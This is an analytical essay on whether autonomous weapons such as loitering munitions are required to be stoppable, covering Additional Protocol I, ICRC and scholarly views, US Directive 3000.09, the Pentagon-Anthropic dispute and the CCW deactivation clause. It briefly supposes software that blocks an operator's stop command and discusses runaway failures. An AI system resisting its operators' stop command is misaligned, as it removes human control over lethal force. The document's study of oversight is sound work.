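The general rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b), part of a list of required precautions, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but *Command Responsibility* (2021), a law journal article, notes that the country supports many of its provisions. The customary version of the rule, as the ICRC states it, requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

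The paragraph doesn't specify who must act. The duties just before it fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but lawyers usually take this one to include the people carrying out the attack. If the operator of the loitering munition recognises the crane on the lorry, she has to call the munition off. If her commander learns about the crane from a scout, he has to order her to call it off.

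A policy of stopping any weapon that misbehaves goes further than this duty. The protocol defines attacks as violence against the adversary, which excludes the burst at Lohatla, a stray boat and a helicopter wandering towards Washington. The shooting down of the Tornado is less clear, since the crew that fired believed they were attacking the enemy, but the law of war mainly protects civilians and people who can no longer fight, and gives an army's own pilots little protection from its mistakes. In other cases the law requires a stop even though the weapon is working perfectly, for instance when a civilian convoy halts beside the depot that a missile is about to hit.

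### Whether the weapon has to be recallable

On a strict reading, the duty to cancel an attack implies an ability to intervene, because an army can't fulfil that duty with a weapon that gives it no means of cancelling. The ICRC comes close to this reading. It argues that instructions given before an attack can't be enough on their own, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack. Designers therefore need to let the user monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. Campaigners have asked for the same thing in their definitions of meaningful human control. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) quotes a list from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, that includes a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. A list from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, has no such item.

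On a lenient reading, the duty binds only people who can still act. An artillery crew can't recall a shell, and many missiles can't receive commands after launch, yet hardly anybody considers these weapons unlawful for that reason. The customary rule requires what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, and it isn't possible to recall a shell. The words "becomes apparent" also suggest that someone must have learned of a reason to stop the attack, and an army that can't see the target won't learn of one.

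Under the lenient reading alone, an army would benefit from leaving out the camera and the radio. But Article 57 also requires planners to take all feasible precautions when they choose a weapon. The ICRC argues from this that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an army from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If two munitions are available and only one has a receiver, the planner may have to choose that one. The ICRC's argument is probably the best account of current law, since it explains why shells are lawful while leaving out a receiver for no good reason may not be. It helps much less where jamming would make the receiver useless, because then neither munition allows a precaution that the other doesn't.

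The argument from shells also has limits. If there is a 1-in-200 chance each minute that a civilian vehicle stops beside the target and stays there, the risk grows the longer the weapon is under way after the last human decision.

| Weapon | Minutes until impact | Chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 1 | 0.5% |
| Cruise missile | 60 | 26% |
| Loitering munition | 360 | 84% |

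A crew cannot recall a shell, but it lands only a minute after they judge the target, whereas a loitering munition may strike six hours after its commander's judgment. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, argue that such weapons leave a state with a duty of care towards civilians that it has no practical way to fulfil. They would normally require a human to choose each target, and would treat the ability to loiter as a reason for more human control.

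The ICRC wants a new treaty to require effective supervision and timely intervention "to the maximum extent feasible", and otherwise a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, so it does not insist on a stop command in every case. In one passage it describes this fallback in almost the same words as the 1996 protocol's clause on scattered anti-vehicle mines, and the deactivation clause proposed in Geneva has a similar structure. The ICRC also says that technical features such as self-deactivation don't by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions, so a commander whose weapon has a timer still has to consider who may enter the area before the timer runs out. It acknowledges that states disagree about which of these limits already follow from existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) still relied on the same legal analysis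 in August.

### When somebody has to check, and whether a machine may do it

How long the duty to cancel lasts depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when a human activates the weapon. Before then, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time during its operation. This is very demanding, which is why the ICRC wants small areas, short durations and places without civilians. On this view, if a munition loiters for six hours, the attack lasts all six, and if a civilian bus enters the area in the fourth hour, the duty to cancel applies at once. If the attack began only when the munition selected a target, the duty might last less than a minute.

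Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that a commander cannot finish verifying targets before activating the weapon. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari reads this duty as applying to the actual object the weapon will hit, which nobody knows when the weapon starts its search. At that point the commander can approve rocket launchers as a category, but not the particular launcher.

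If Sari is right, either a person or the machine has to do the rest of the verification. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, would allow the machine to do it. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, and that weapons may one day perform it as well as people or better. A munition that recognised the crane and broke off by itself would then seem to have fulfilled the duty to cancel. The wording permits this reading because it doesn't specify who must cancel the attack.

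The ICRC rejects the idea because it reads the rules as requiring human judgment in context. The idea also has a practical problem, because the software that chose the crane will probably make the same mistake when it checks the target again. A different sensor or program might do better, but it would still look only for the exceptions its designers had thought of. A person can call off an attack for a reason that nobody anticipated, if she sees it in time.

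### Intervention as a way of managing risk

The legal scholar McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, starts from the fact that the law of war doesn't mention autonomous weapons and has very little on how people must control weapons of any kind. So any required level of intervention has to be inferred from the general rules. He uses "intervention" for all the direct work of operating a weapon, including assessing a target and pulling the trigger, but not for the wider measures by which a state controls force, such as reviewing weapons, training soldiers and setting rules of engagement.

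McFarland's next premise is that the rules bind people, whatever the machine does. People who have to ensure that an attack is lawful must remain able to do so in practice. They need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough influence over the weapon to change its behaviour when circumstances change.

It is hard to say how much ability to intervene is enough. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but in practice states tolerate missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that nobody watches. An unlawful result may also be no more likely with an autonomous weapon, even if people are less able to intervene. McFarland therefore proposes treating the requirement as one of managing risk. The person responsible for a manual weapon has to operate it properly. Because an autonomous weapon's control system does part of the operating, the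 responsible person's task becomes watching for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation, and responding to them.

Many of these risks exist with any weapon. McFarland names three that are specific to autonomous weapons: complex control software, the tendency of automated systems to fail in situations their designers did not prepare them for, and "runaway failure", in which a weapon goes wrong and nobody can intervene.

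The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reports apparent agreement among states and experts that users need some knowledge of how a weapon works and how it will interact with its surroundings, which lends some support to the information half of McFarland's test. States still disagree about whether unpredictability is enough reason to prohibit a weapon. McFarland has to require both information and influence, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had influence over their weapon but lacked the information to use it well.

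Arithmetic helps to show why runaway failure deserves separate treatment. Suppose that an army launches 100 munitions and each has a 1-in-200 chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong attacks is:

*100 × 1/200 = 0.5*

Now suppose that all 100 run the same software, and that there is a 1-in-200 chance of meeting conditions that make every one of them fail, such as a local type of lorry that looks like a rocket launcher. The expected number is the same:

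*1/200 × 100 = 0.5*

But in the first case there is less than a 1-in-500 chance of more than three wrong attacks, and in the second there is a 1-in-200 chance of a hundred. If somebody can stop the remaining munitions after five wrong attacks, the expected number of wrong attacks in the second case falls to 1/200 × 5 = 0.025. In the first case, stopping after an error prevents very few wrong attacks, because the other munitions are no more likely to fail than before. A weapon can therefore have a low average error rate and still need a stop command. For the command to help, the army must also launch the munitions in stages, because if all hundred attack at once, nobody has time to stop the rest after the first five go wrong.

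Under McFarland's approach, an army can also replace intervention with other measures. The cruise missile with a 60-minute flight faces a 26 percent chance that a civilian vehicle arrives. An operator who could stop it 84 percent of the time, like the operator of six munitions, would reduce the risk of hitting the civilians to about 4 percent. A missile that nobody can stop carries the same risk if its flight lasts eight and a half minutes. An army that can't keep a radio link could therefore launch from closer, though that may put its own crews in more danger.

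The approach doesn't settle whether 4 percent is acceptable. That depends on who is likely to be in the vehicle and what the strike would achieve, and McFarland leaves that judgment to others by writing only "unacceptably". A good average also doesn't excuse a known violation. An operator who sees the civilians and has a working radio must call off the missile, however low the risk was when the commander launched it. Risk management is therefore more useful for deciding which weapons an army may buy and launch than for deciding what a person must do on seeing a bus beside the target.

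### Effective control and who answers for the harm

The law also uses control to decide who is responsible for harm that somebody else caused. SIPRI (2022) calls it undisputed that humans must retain responsibility for autonomous weapons, because nobody can hold a machine accountable, but it is harder to identify which person is responsible.

The main precedent for commanders concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured detainees in 1992. In 1998, judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior is responsible for subordinates' crimes only if he has "effective control" over them, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. They convicted Zdravko Mucić, the camp's de facto commander, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić because the prosecution had not proved that he had effective control over the camp and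 its guards. The appeals judges upheld this test in 2001.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, builds on the same idea. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes that forces under his effective control commit because he failed to control them properly. This applies only if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, what they were doing or about to do, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them for investigation.

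This test is closer to the engineering sense of control than many legal ones, because the commander needs real power over events, not just rank. But the power to punish also counts, and while punishing a guard after a killing may deter another killing, nobody can deter a munition. *Command Responsibility* proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. The doctrine can't apply directly to weapons, because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, which a weapon can't do.

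If a munition destroys a civilian bus, prosecutors have to charge the people who designed, ordered or operated it, and prove that they had the state of mind the crime requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that each person may point to their limited role or to the system's unpredictable behaviour. Nobody might then be guilty of an act that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it deliberately. Philosophers discuss a similar gap in moral responsibility. Crootof describes the opposite danger, that a badly trained operator who only rubber-stamps the machine's choices becomes the scapegoat.

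Applying the Čelebići test to weapons would give commanders an incentive to choose ones they cannot stop. If a commander answers only for what he could have prevented, he has less to answer for after launch when his munition has no receiver than when he could have stopped it. The remedy is to examine the launch as well, because a commander who chose a weapon that nobody could stop still had control when he launched it. A court can ask what he knew then about the area and the people in it.

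For states, the question is usually whether an armed group's acts count as the state's own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the rebels' crimes to the United States, because that would have required effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in the Duško Tadić case that "overall control" of an organised group was enough. The International Court kept to its effective control test in 2007.

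A state is responsible for what its soldiers do, even without such a link. The 1996 protocol likewise makes each side responsible for all the mines it has used, including those it no longer watches. A government therefore remains responsible for a drone after its operators lose contact with it.

The degree of control would matter if a state gave autonomous drones to an armed group and kept a code that could disable them. Under the International Court's test, the power to stop an operation probably wouldn't make it the state's own unless the state also directed it. Under the Tadić test, a court might treat the code as one of several signs of overall control. To avoid that finding, a cautious government might hand over the drones without keeping the code, and the people in danger would lose one means of protection.

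### Controlling a machine without steering it

Domestic law often treats people as controlling things that they aren't steering. Smith cites American securities law. Congress deliberately left "control" undefined in 1934, and the regulator later defined it broadly as having power over a company, whether or not one uses it. A shareholder with enough votes therefore controls a company even without casting them. Drink-driving law in many American states is similar. A drunk person behind the wheel of a parked car with the keys to hand can be guilty even if he never starts the engine, because he has "actual physical control" of the car.

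Road traffic law goes further. Under the treaty amendment, a driver controls an automated car if he can override it or switch it off. Smith points out that the amendment exempts systems that comply with international vehicle regulations, so the driver counts as able to control the car even if he can't override one of those systems. As with mines, the states accepted compliance with a technical standard in place of a person's ability to intervene.

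These rules suit their purposes, since the securities regulator wants to know who must follow the disclosure rules and the police want to stop a drunk before he starts the car. A legislature could define control of weapons in the same way and treat a commander as controlling every munition he has launched. That would settle who must answer for a strike, but it would not require anyone to be able to stop it. A court can often order compensation for a misled investor, but a lawsuit by the crane driver's family would not bring him back. A rule meant to prevent his death has to specify what the operator must be able to see and how quickly a stop command must work.

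## The US directive on autonomy in weapons: judgment in place of control

The law of war doesn't clearly require an army to be able to stop every weapon it launches, and some governments have written their own policies on this. The best known is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from November 2012 and binds the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). The directive requires designers to let the people who use a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require meaningful human control. The Congressional Research Service points out that it doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons either, contrary to a number of news reports.

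### Which version applies

The department revised the directive in January 2023, the first major update since 2012 according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version and required it to review the directive every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security, so the 2023 text was in force at least until then. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and some provisions may have changed since.

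People who know the policy disagreed about how much the rewrite would matter. Michael Horowitz, a former official who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the president's memorandum. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the signing, fearing that a rapid update might cut testing short or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

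The department can also set part of the directive aside without rewriting it. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review. The design rules still apply under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check that the weapon meets them. Congress now requires the department to report each waiver, and to explain any change to the directive within 30 days. These reports go to Congress, so a waiver could be in effect without the public knowing. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through the review.

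### Keeping to the commander's limits

The directive's main rule on misbehaviour is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match what the commander and operator intended, and within other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only the time frame.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a square ten kilometres across for two hours. If a strong wind carries it outside the square, or the two hours run out while it is chasing a lorry, the munition must break off or request instructions from its operator. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, it must break off. This is an automatic safeguard, because the machine detects the problem and acts on it. The rule doesn't protect the driver of the lorry with the folded crane, because the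 lorry is inside the square and the time hasn't run out, so the munition detects no problem.

The directive doesn't require a working link as long as the munition stays within its limits. In 2012 the department had a rule that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its link, it must not start selecting targets that no operator had chosen. The 2023 text omits this rule and deals with the problem by classification instead. A drone designed to choose its own targets once jamming cuts its link has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs the senior review, but the reviewers may approve it.

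The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It has to show which actions the system will take and which the operator must take, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The officer whose order released the missile at the F/A-18 in 2003 needed such an interface, because he lost track of what readying a launcher would do in automatic mode. But a clear deactivation procedure can still work too late, and the rule doesn't specify whether the procedure has to work after launch, at what distance or how fast.

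Only operator-supervised weapons have to give their operators time to intervene. The directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised, so the department may approve one that nobody can override.

Supervised weapons often get less scrutiny from senior officials than unsupervised ones. They need no senior review if they defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and target only objects, such as missiles and aircraft. Ships' guns in automatic mode fit this description, and a Patriot battery guarding an air base probably does too. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the best evidence that a human veto is often not a dependable safeguard, which weakens the case for the exemption. Exempt weapons must still follow the general rules on testing, training and interfaces, as well as the department's ordinary procedures for buying equipment.

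The directive also provides a remedy for errors that nobody stops in time. Before the forces receive a weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour they discover later. If such a rule had existed and someone had acted on it, the Army might have narrowed Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles after its tests revealed the problem. Reprogramming protects later aircraft but not one already on the screen, which a stop command could protect.

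The directive applies only to weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms, as well as mines, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It would probably not cover the Fire Scout that flew towards Washington on a test flight, or an unarmed drone boat, even if the same software later steers an armed boat.

### What counts as a failure

The department defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or the system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". The last "or" means that a weapon fails if it departs from its specification, and also if it follows a poor specification and so performs as designed but not as intended. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists shows that the list of possible causes, which also includes human error and jamming, was already nearly the same in 2012.

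An unintended engagement includes both force against the wrong target and civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It is defined by whom or what the system hits, whereas a failure is defined by how the system performs. Either can occur without the other, as in some of the earlier accidents and examples.

| Case | Failure? | Unintended engagement? |
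|---|---|---|
| F/A-18, 2003: false track, misunderstood order | Yes | Yes |
| Tornado, 2003: crew fires at a misidentified aircraft | Yes | Yes, if the crew's target was a missile and not whatever the symbol stood for |
| Fire Scout, 2010: wrong route after lost link | Yes | No, because it used no force |
| Munition attacks a crane that looks like a rocket launcher | Yes, though it meets its specification | Yes |
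| Missile hits a depot just after a civilian convoy stops there | Doubtful, since it does what its users asked | Yes, if the harm is excessive |
| Software blocks a stop command and destroys a real rocket launcher | Yes | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the definition doesn't specify when the commander's intention counts. She wanted to destroy the launcher when the munition took off, but changed her mind when the launcher's crew raised a white flag. The munition hit an intended target if her intention at launch counts, but not if her intention at impact does. The second reading makes more sense, since a later order replaces an earlier one, but it requires a way for the later order to reach the munition, and a munition with no receiver can only act on the first.

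The definitions cover malfunctions, poor specifications and enemy deception well. They also cover a system that works against its operators, at least when it prevents them from doing something they intended to be able to do. They don't cover a commander who deliberately chooses the wrong target. If the weapon does what he asked, it hasn't failed, and the law of war governs his conduct.

The department wants unintended engagements to be rare enough, and their effects limited enough, to be acceptable "while meeting mission objectives". It doesn't aim to eliminate failures, and it adds that this doesn't mean never attacking. This approach resembles McFarland's idea of managing risk and has the same gap, because the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. Officials must set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability themselves. By comparison, American test ranges publish a figure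 of 0.999 for the system that ends a stray drone's flight.

### Why judgment and not control

Under this policy, people exercise judgment mainly when they decide to use the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the requirement concerns human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without anyone steering it or approving each target.

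The directive uses the word "control" where a person picks the target or steers the machine. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one where "operator control is retained" over the choice of targets, and a remotely operated platform as one that somebody actively controls. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the drafters used "judgment" instead, so they were at least open about the operator's loss of control.

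The United States defended this choice in a working paper that it submitted to the Geneva talks in August 2018. It argued that a weapon should carry out the intentions of the people who use it. Control is one means to that end, and the law of war doesn't require it as such. The law does require commanders to spare civilians. On this view, if a machine helps them do that better than manual control would, insisting on manual control makes the result worse.

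This is plainly true of some weapons. A gunner has full control of an unguided shell until firing, but wind and small errors in aim then affect where it lands. A guided shell corrects its own course and is more likely to hit the intended target. Automation can also rescue people from their own mistakes. The US Air Force fits its F-16 fighters with software that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up and then hands control back to the pilot. A pilot who has blacked out in a tight turn cannot fly the aircraft, and the software does what he would want.

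The 2018 paper also argues that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, if all he does is press a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Two years earlier, Roff and Moyes had used nearly the same example to show what meaningful human control is not. Both sides agree that this operator isn't enough, but the campaigners concluded that control must be "meaningful", while the Americans concluded that the standard should be judgment instead.

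The word "appropriate" in the American phrase is deliberately loose. The paper explains that its meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. A ship's gun that has six seconds to stop a missile can't involve people in the same way as a munition that patrols for hours. A fixed standard would be either impossible for the gun to meet or far too easy for the munition.

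Human judgment also goes wrong when people have plenty of control. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, but he still opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat, where a child by the roadside may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. His case supports the American claim that machines can improve human decisions, but gives much less support to letting machines decide in place of people in a crowded street.

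### Errors that appear after launch

Critics of the American wording, including the ICRC in its reading of the law, reply that judgment exercised before launch can't correct an error that appears afterwards. The commander's judgment may have been sound when she made it, but it is out of date if a bus stops beside the target forty minutes after launch.

The American side has an answer in the directive's limits on time and area. If judgment goes stale, the commander can keep the attack short, and deciding how long to let the weapon run is part of her judgment. This works well for quick attacks. Take the earlier assumption of a 1-in-200 chance each minute that a civilian vehicle stops beside the target and stays. A commander willing to accept a 5 percent chance that this has happened could let the attack last about ten minutes:

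*ln 0.95 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 10.2 minutes*

A munition that loiters for six hours far exceeds that limit. The directive contains no such calculation, and a commander who intends a six-hour patrol complies with the rule on time frames if the munition stops after six hours.

The F-16 example also supports the American argument less than it first seems to. No pilot wants to fly into a mountain, so the software can work without checking the pilot's intention, using little more than the aircraft's position, speed and a map of the terrain. A commander's intention about a target depends on who is near it and on orders that may change. The more that intention depends on facts that emerge during the attack, the less of it anyone can write into software beforehand.

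The American paper is most persuasive when it compares an automated weapon with a hand-operated one. But its critics mostly don't want to replace guidance software with joysticks. They want the automated weapon to have a stop command as well. Suppose that a munition steered by hand hits the wrong object once in 50 attacks, and an automated one once in 200. In 1,000 attacks:

*steered by hand: 1,000 × 1/50 = 20 wrong targets*

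*automated, with no stop command: 1,000 × 1/200 = 5*

*automated, with an operator who stops 84 percent of wrong attacks: 5 × 0.16 = 0.8*

On these invented figures, the Americans are right that automation performs better than manual control, and the critics are right that a stop command improves the automated weapon further. The two sides disagree about situations where a stop command has drawbacks, because the radio reveals the operator's position, the enemy jams the link, or anxious operators break off correct attacks. The word "appropriate" in the directive lets the department decide in each case that the drawbacks are too great.

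It also makes the decision very hard to check. If the reviewers' standard varies from weapon to weapon, outsiders can learn it only by seeing which weapons pass, and the department doesn't publish that. Human Rights Watch (2023), writing with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, asked for transparent reviews and limited use of the waiver. It also noted that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has been active in the use of armed drones, and called for national law and a treaty. Since then, Congress has secured a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The reports give legislators a way to find out how reviewers interpret "appropriate", even if the public can't.

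### The power to disengage or deactivate

The closest the directive comes to a general stop requirement is a principle taken from an earlier document. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive applies to AI in weapons. The fifth, "governable", calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and "the ability to disengage or ...".

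The principle doesn't specify who or what must disengage the system, so an automatic cut-off could satisfy it with no human involved. The department's advisers on innovation had proposed the words "human or automated" in 2019, but the adopted version left them out. NATO adopted a similar principle in 2021, and the United States put another version into its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that more than 50 states have endorsed.

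| Text | What has to be possible when a system misbehaves | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' proposal, 2019 | Disengaging or deactivating it | A human or the machine |
| US principle, 2020 | Disengaging or deactivating it | Not specified |
| NATO principle, 2021 | Taking steps, such as disengaging or deactivating it | Not specified, but "appropriate human-machine interaction" is required |
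| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Disengaging or deactivating it | Not specified |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Responding, for example by disengaging or deactivating it | Not specified |

In the NATO text and the final Declaration, deactivation is only an example of what a state might do, so a state could comply in some other way, perhaps by sending the weapon home or narrowing its mission. This flexibility has an engineering justification, because switching a machine off is sometimes the more dangerous choice. But it also allows a state to endorse the Declaration and field a weapon that can't be deactivated, provided the weapon has some other safeguard. None of the five texts sets a time limit for the response to work.

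The president's memorandum of June 2026 reintroduces the idea of control as "controllability". The White House wants AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the new directive has to be consistent with that policy. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This is nearly control in the engineering sense, but it sets no deadline for the correction. If the department applies this definition to weapons, judgment before launch will not be enough, because nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has lost all contact. The department could also read "as needed" to mean that a weapon needs no correction while it stays within its limits.

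In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that AI projects at the Pentagon, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target-recognition software.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised the question of who decides whether software is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic and three other companies AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. Anthropic refused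 to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The department wasn't publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about whether to permit future use.

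Directive 3000.09 assigns this judgment to the department. The department's testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and they must look for behaviour nobody anticipated. A contract that allows every lawful use therefore doesn't excuse the department from testing whether the weapon is reliable. Amodei doubted whether any current model could pass such tests. A model that can respond to almost anything is also hard to test, because testers can try only a small fraction of the situations it might meet.

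In response to the refusal, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a district court blocked the measures on 26 March, but an appeals court denied Anthropic's request for a stay on 8 April. According to the Congressional Research Service, that denial undid the district court's ruling.

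The June memorandum made the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The security argument for this is sound, because a supplier's remote off switch is one more stop command that an enemy could steal, and the company could use it during a battle for its own reasons. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight.

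But the policy removes a check. Before June, a supplier that thought its model unfit for a weapon could prohibit that use in the contract and perhaps block it technically. Now the main safeguard is the department's own review, which is largely secret and which one official can waive. Congress may add another safeguard. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that in June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Unlike the directive, which the secretary can rewrite in 90 days, a statute would bind the department until Congress changed it.

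## The Geneva negotiations and the power to deactivate

The US directive binds only US forces. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and land mines, to this 1980 treaty. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. They last added a protocol in 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

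In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to agree on elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text as the talks went on. One clause dealt with switching a weapon off.

### What "and/or" permits

The GGE on LAWS, in its version of 18 December 2025, listed five measures through which states should ensure human judgment and control. The fourth was to ensure that an autonomous weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" carries a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A state could therefore meet this measure with a stop command, an automatic mechanism or both.

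These options differ greatly in how well they protect people near the weapon. Suppose a loitering munition with fuel for eight hours is sent on a six-hour patrol, and a reason to stop it arises at a random moment in the patrol, on average three hours after launch. Jamming blocks the radio link half of the time. A timer, if the munition has one, disarms it after six hours; otherwise it keeps searching until its fuel runs out. The table shows how long, on average, the munition stays dangerous after the reason to stop it arises.

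| Design | Link works | Link jammed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Timer only | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Stop command only | Under a minute | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Stop command and timer | Under a minute | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Stop command, and disarms on losing contact | Under a minute | Seconds at most | Under a minute |

Every design except the first satisfies the clause. The last is by far the safest for civilians, but an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, so an army at war has a strong reason to choose one of the others.

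The clause is also weaker than it seems. "Timely" applies to deactivation and not to the automatic mechanisms, so a state could comply by fitting a munition that has eight hours of fuel with a timer that disarms it after thirty days. The drafters didn't specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon, or that anyone must be able to do so after launch. They also wrote that states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than "must".

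In some cases there is good reason to accept an automatic mechanism alone. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, for example, so a submerged weapon usually can't receive a stop command. A flat duty to provide one would rule out such weapons even in waters where no civilian ship sails. The ICRC's proposal accepts an automatic mechanism only where timely intervention isn't feasible, which is better than the "and/or" in the December draft. Under the ICRC's wording, an army that could maintain a radio link would have to provide a stop command, whereas the December draft would let it choose a timer because that is cheaper.

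### From the December draft to the adopted report

In den Bosch issued a new version of the rolling text on 5 June 2026. He put that text into a draft report in July and circulated further suggestions in August, as he explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final session's opening day. He revised the report again on 3 September. The wording was still unfinished the next afternoon, so he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

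The fullest published comparison of the June draft with the final report is *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* ("Will AI weapons with a lower threshold of 'human control' end in disaster?"), a 2026 article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21. The table combines the article's findings with the text of the December draft.

| Provision | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation or an automatic mechanism | Yes | Yes | Probably |
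| Limit on the number of engagements | Yes | Yes | No |
| No change of mission by the system itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| No making or acquiring of weapons that can't be used lawfully | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of later modifications | Yes | Yes | No |
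| Order of the key phrase | Human judgment and control | Human judgment and control | Control and human judgment |

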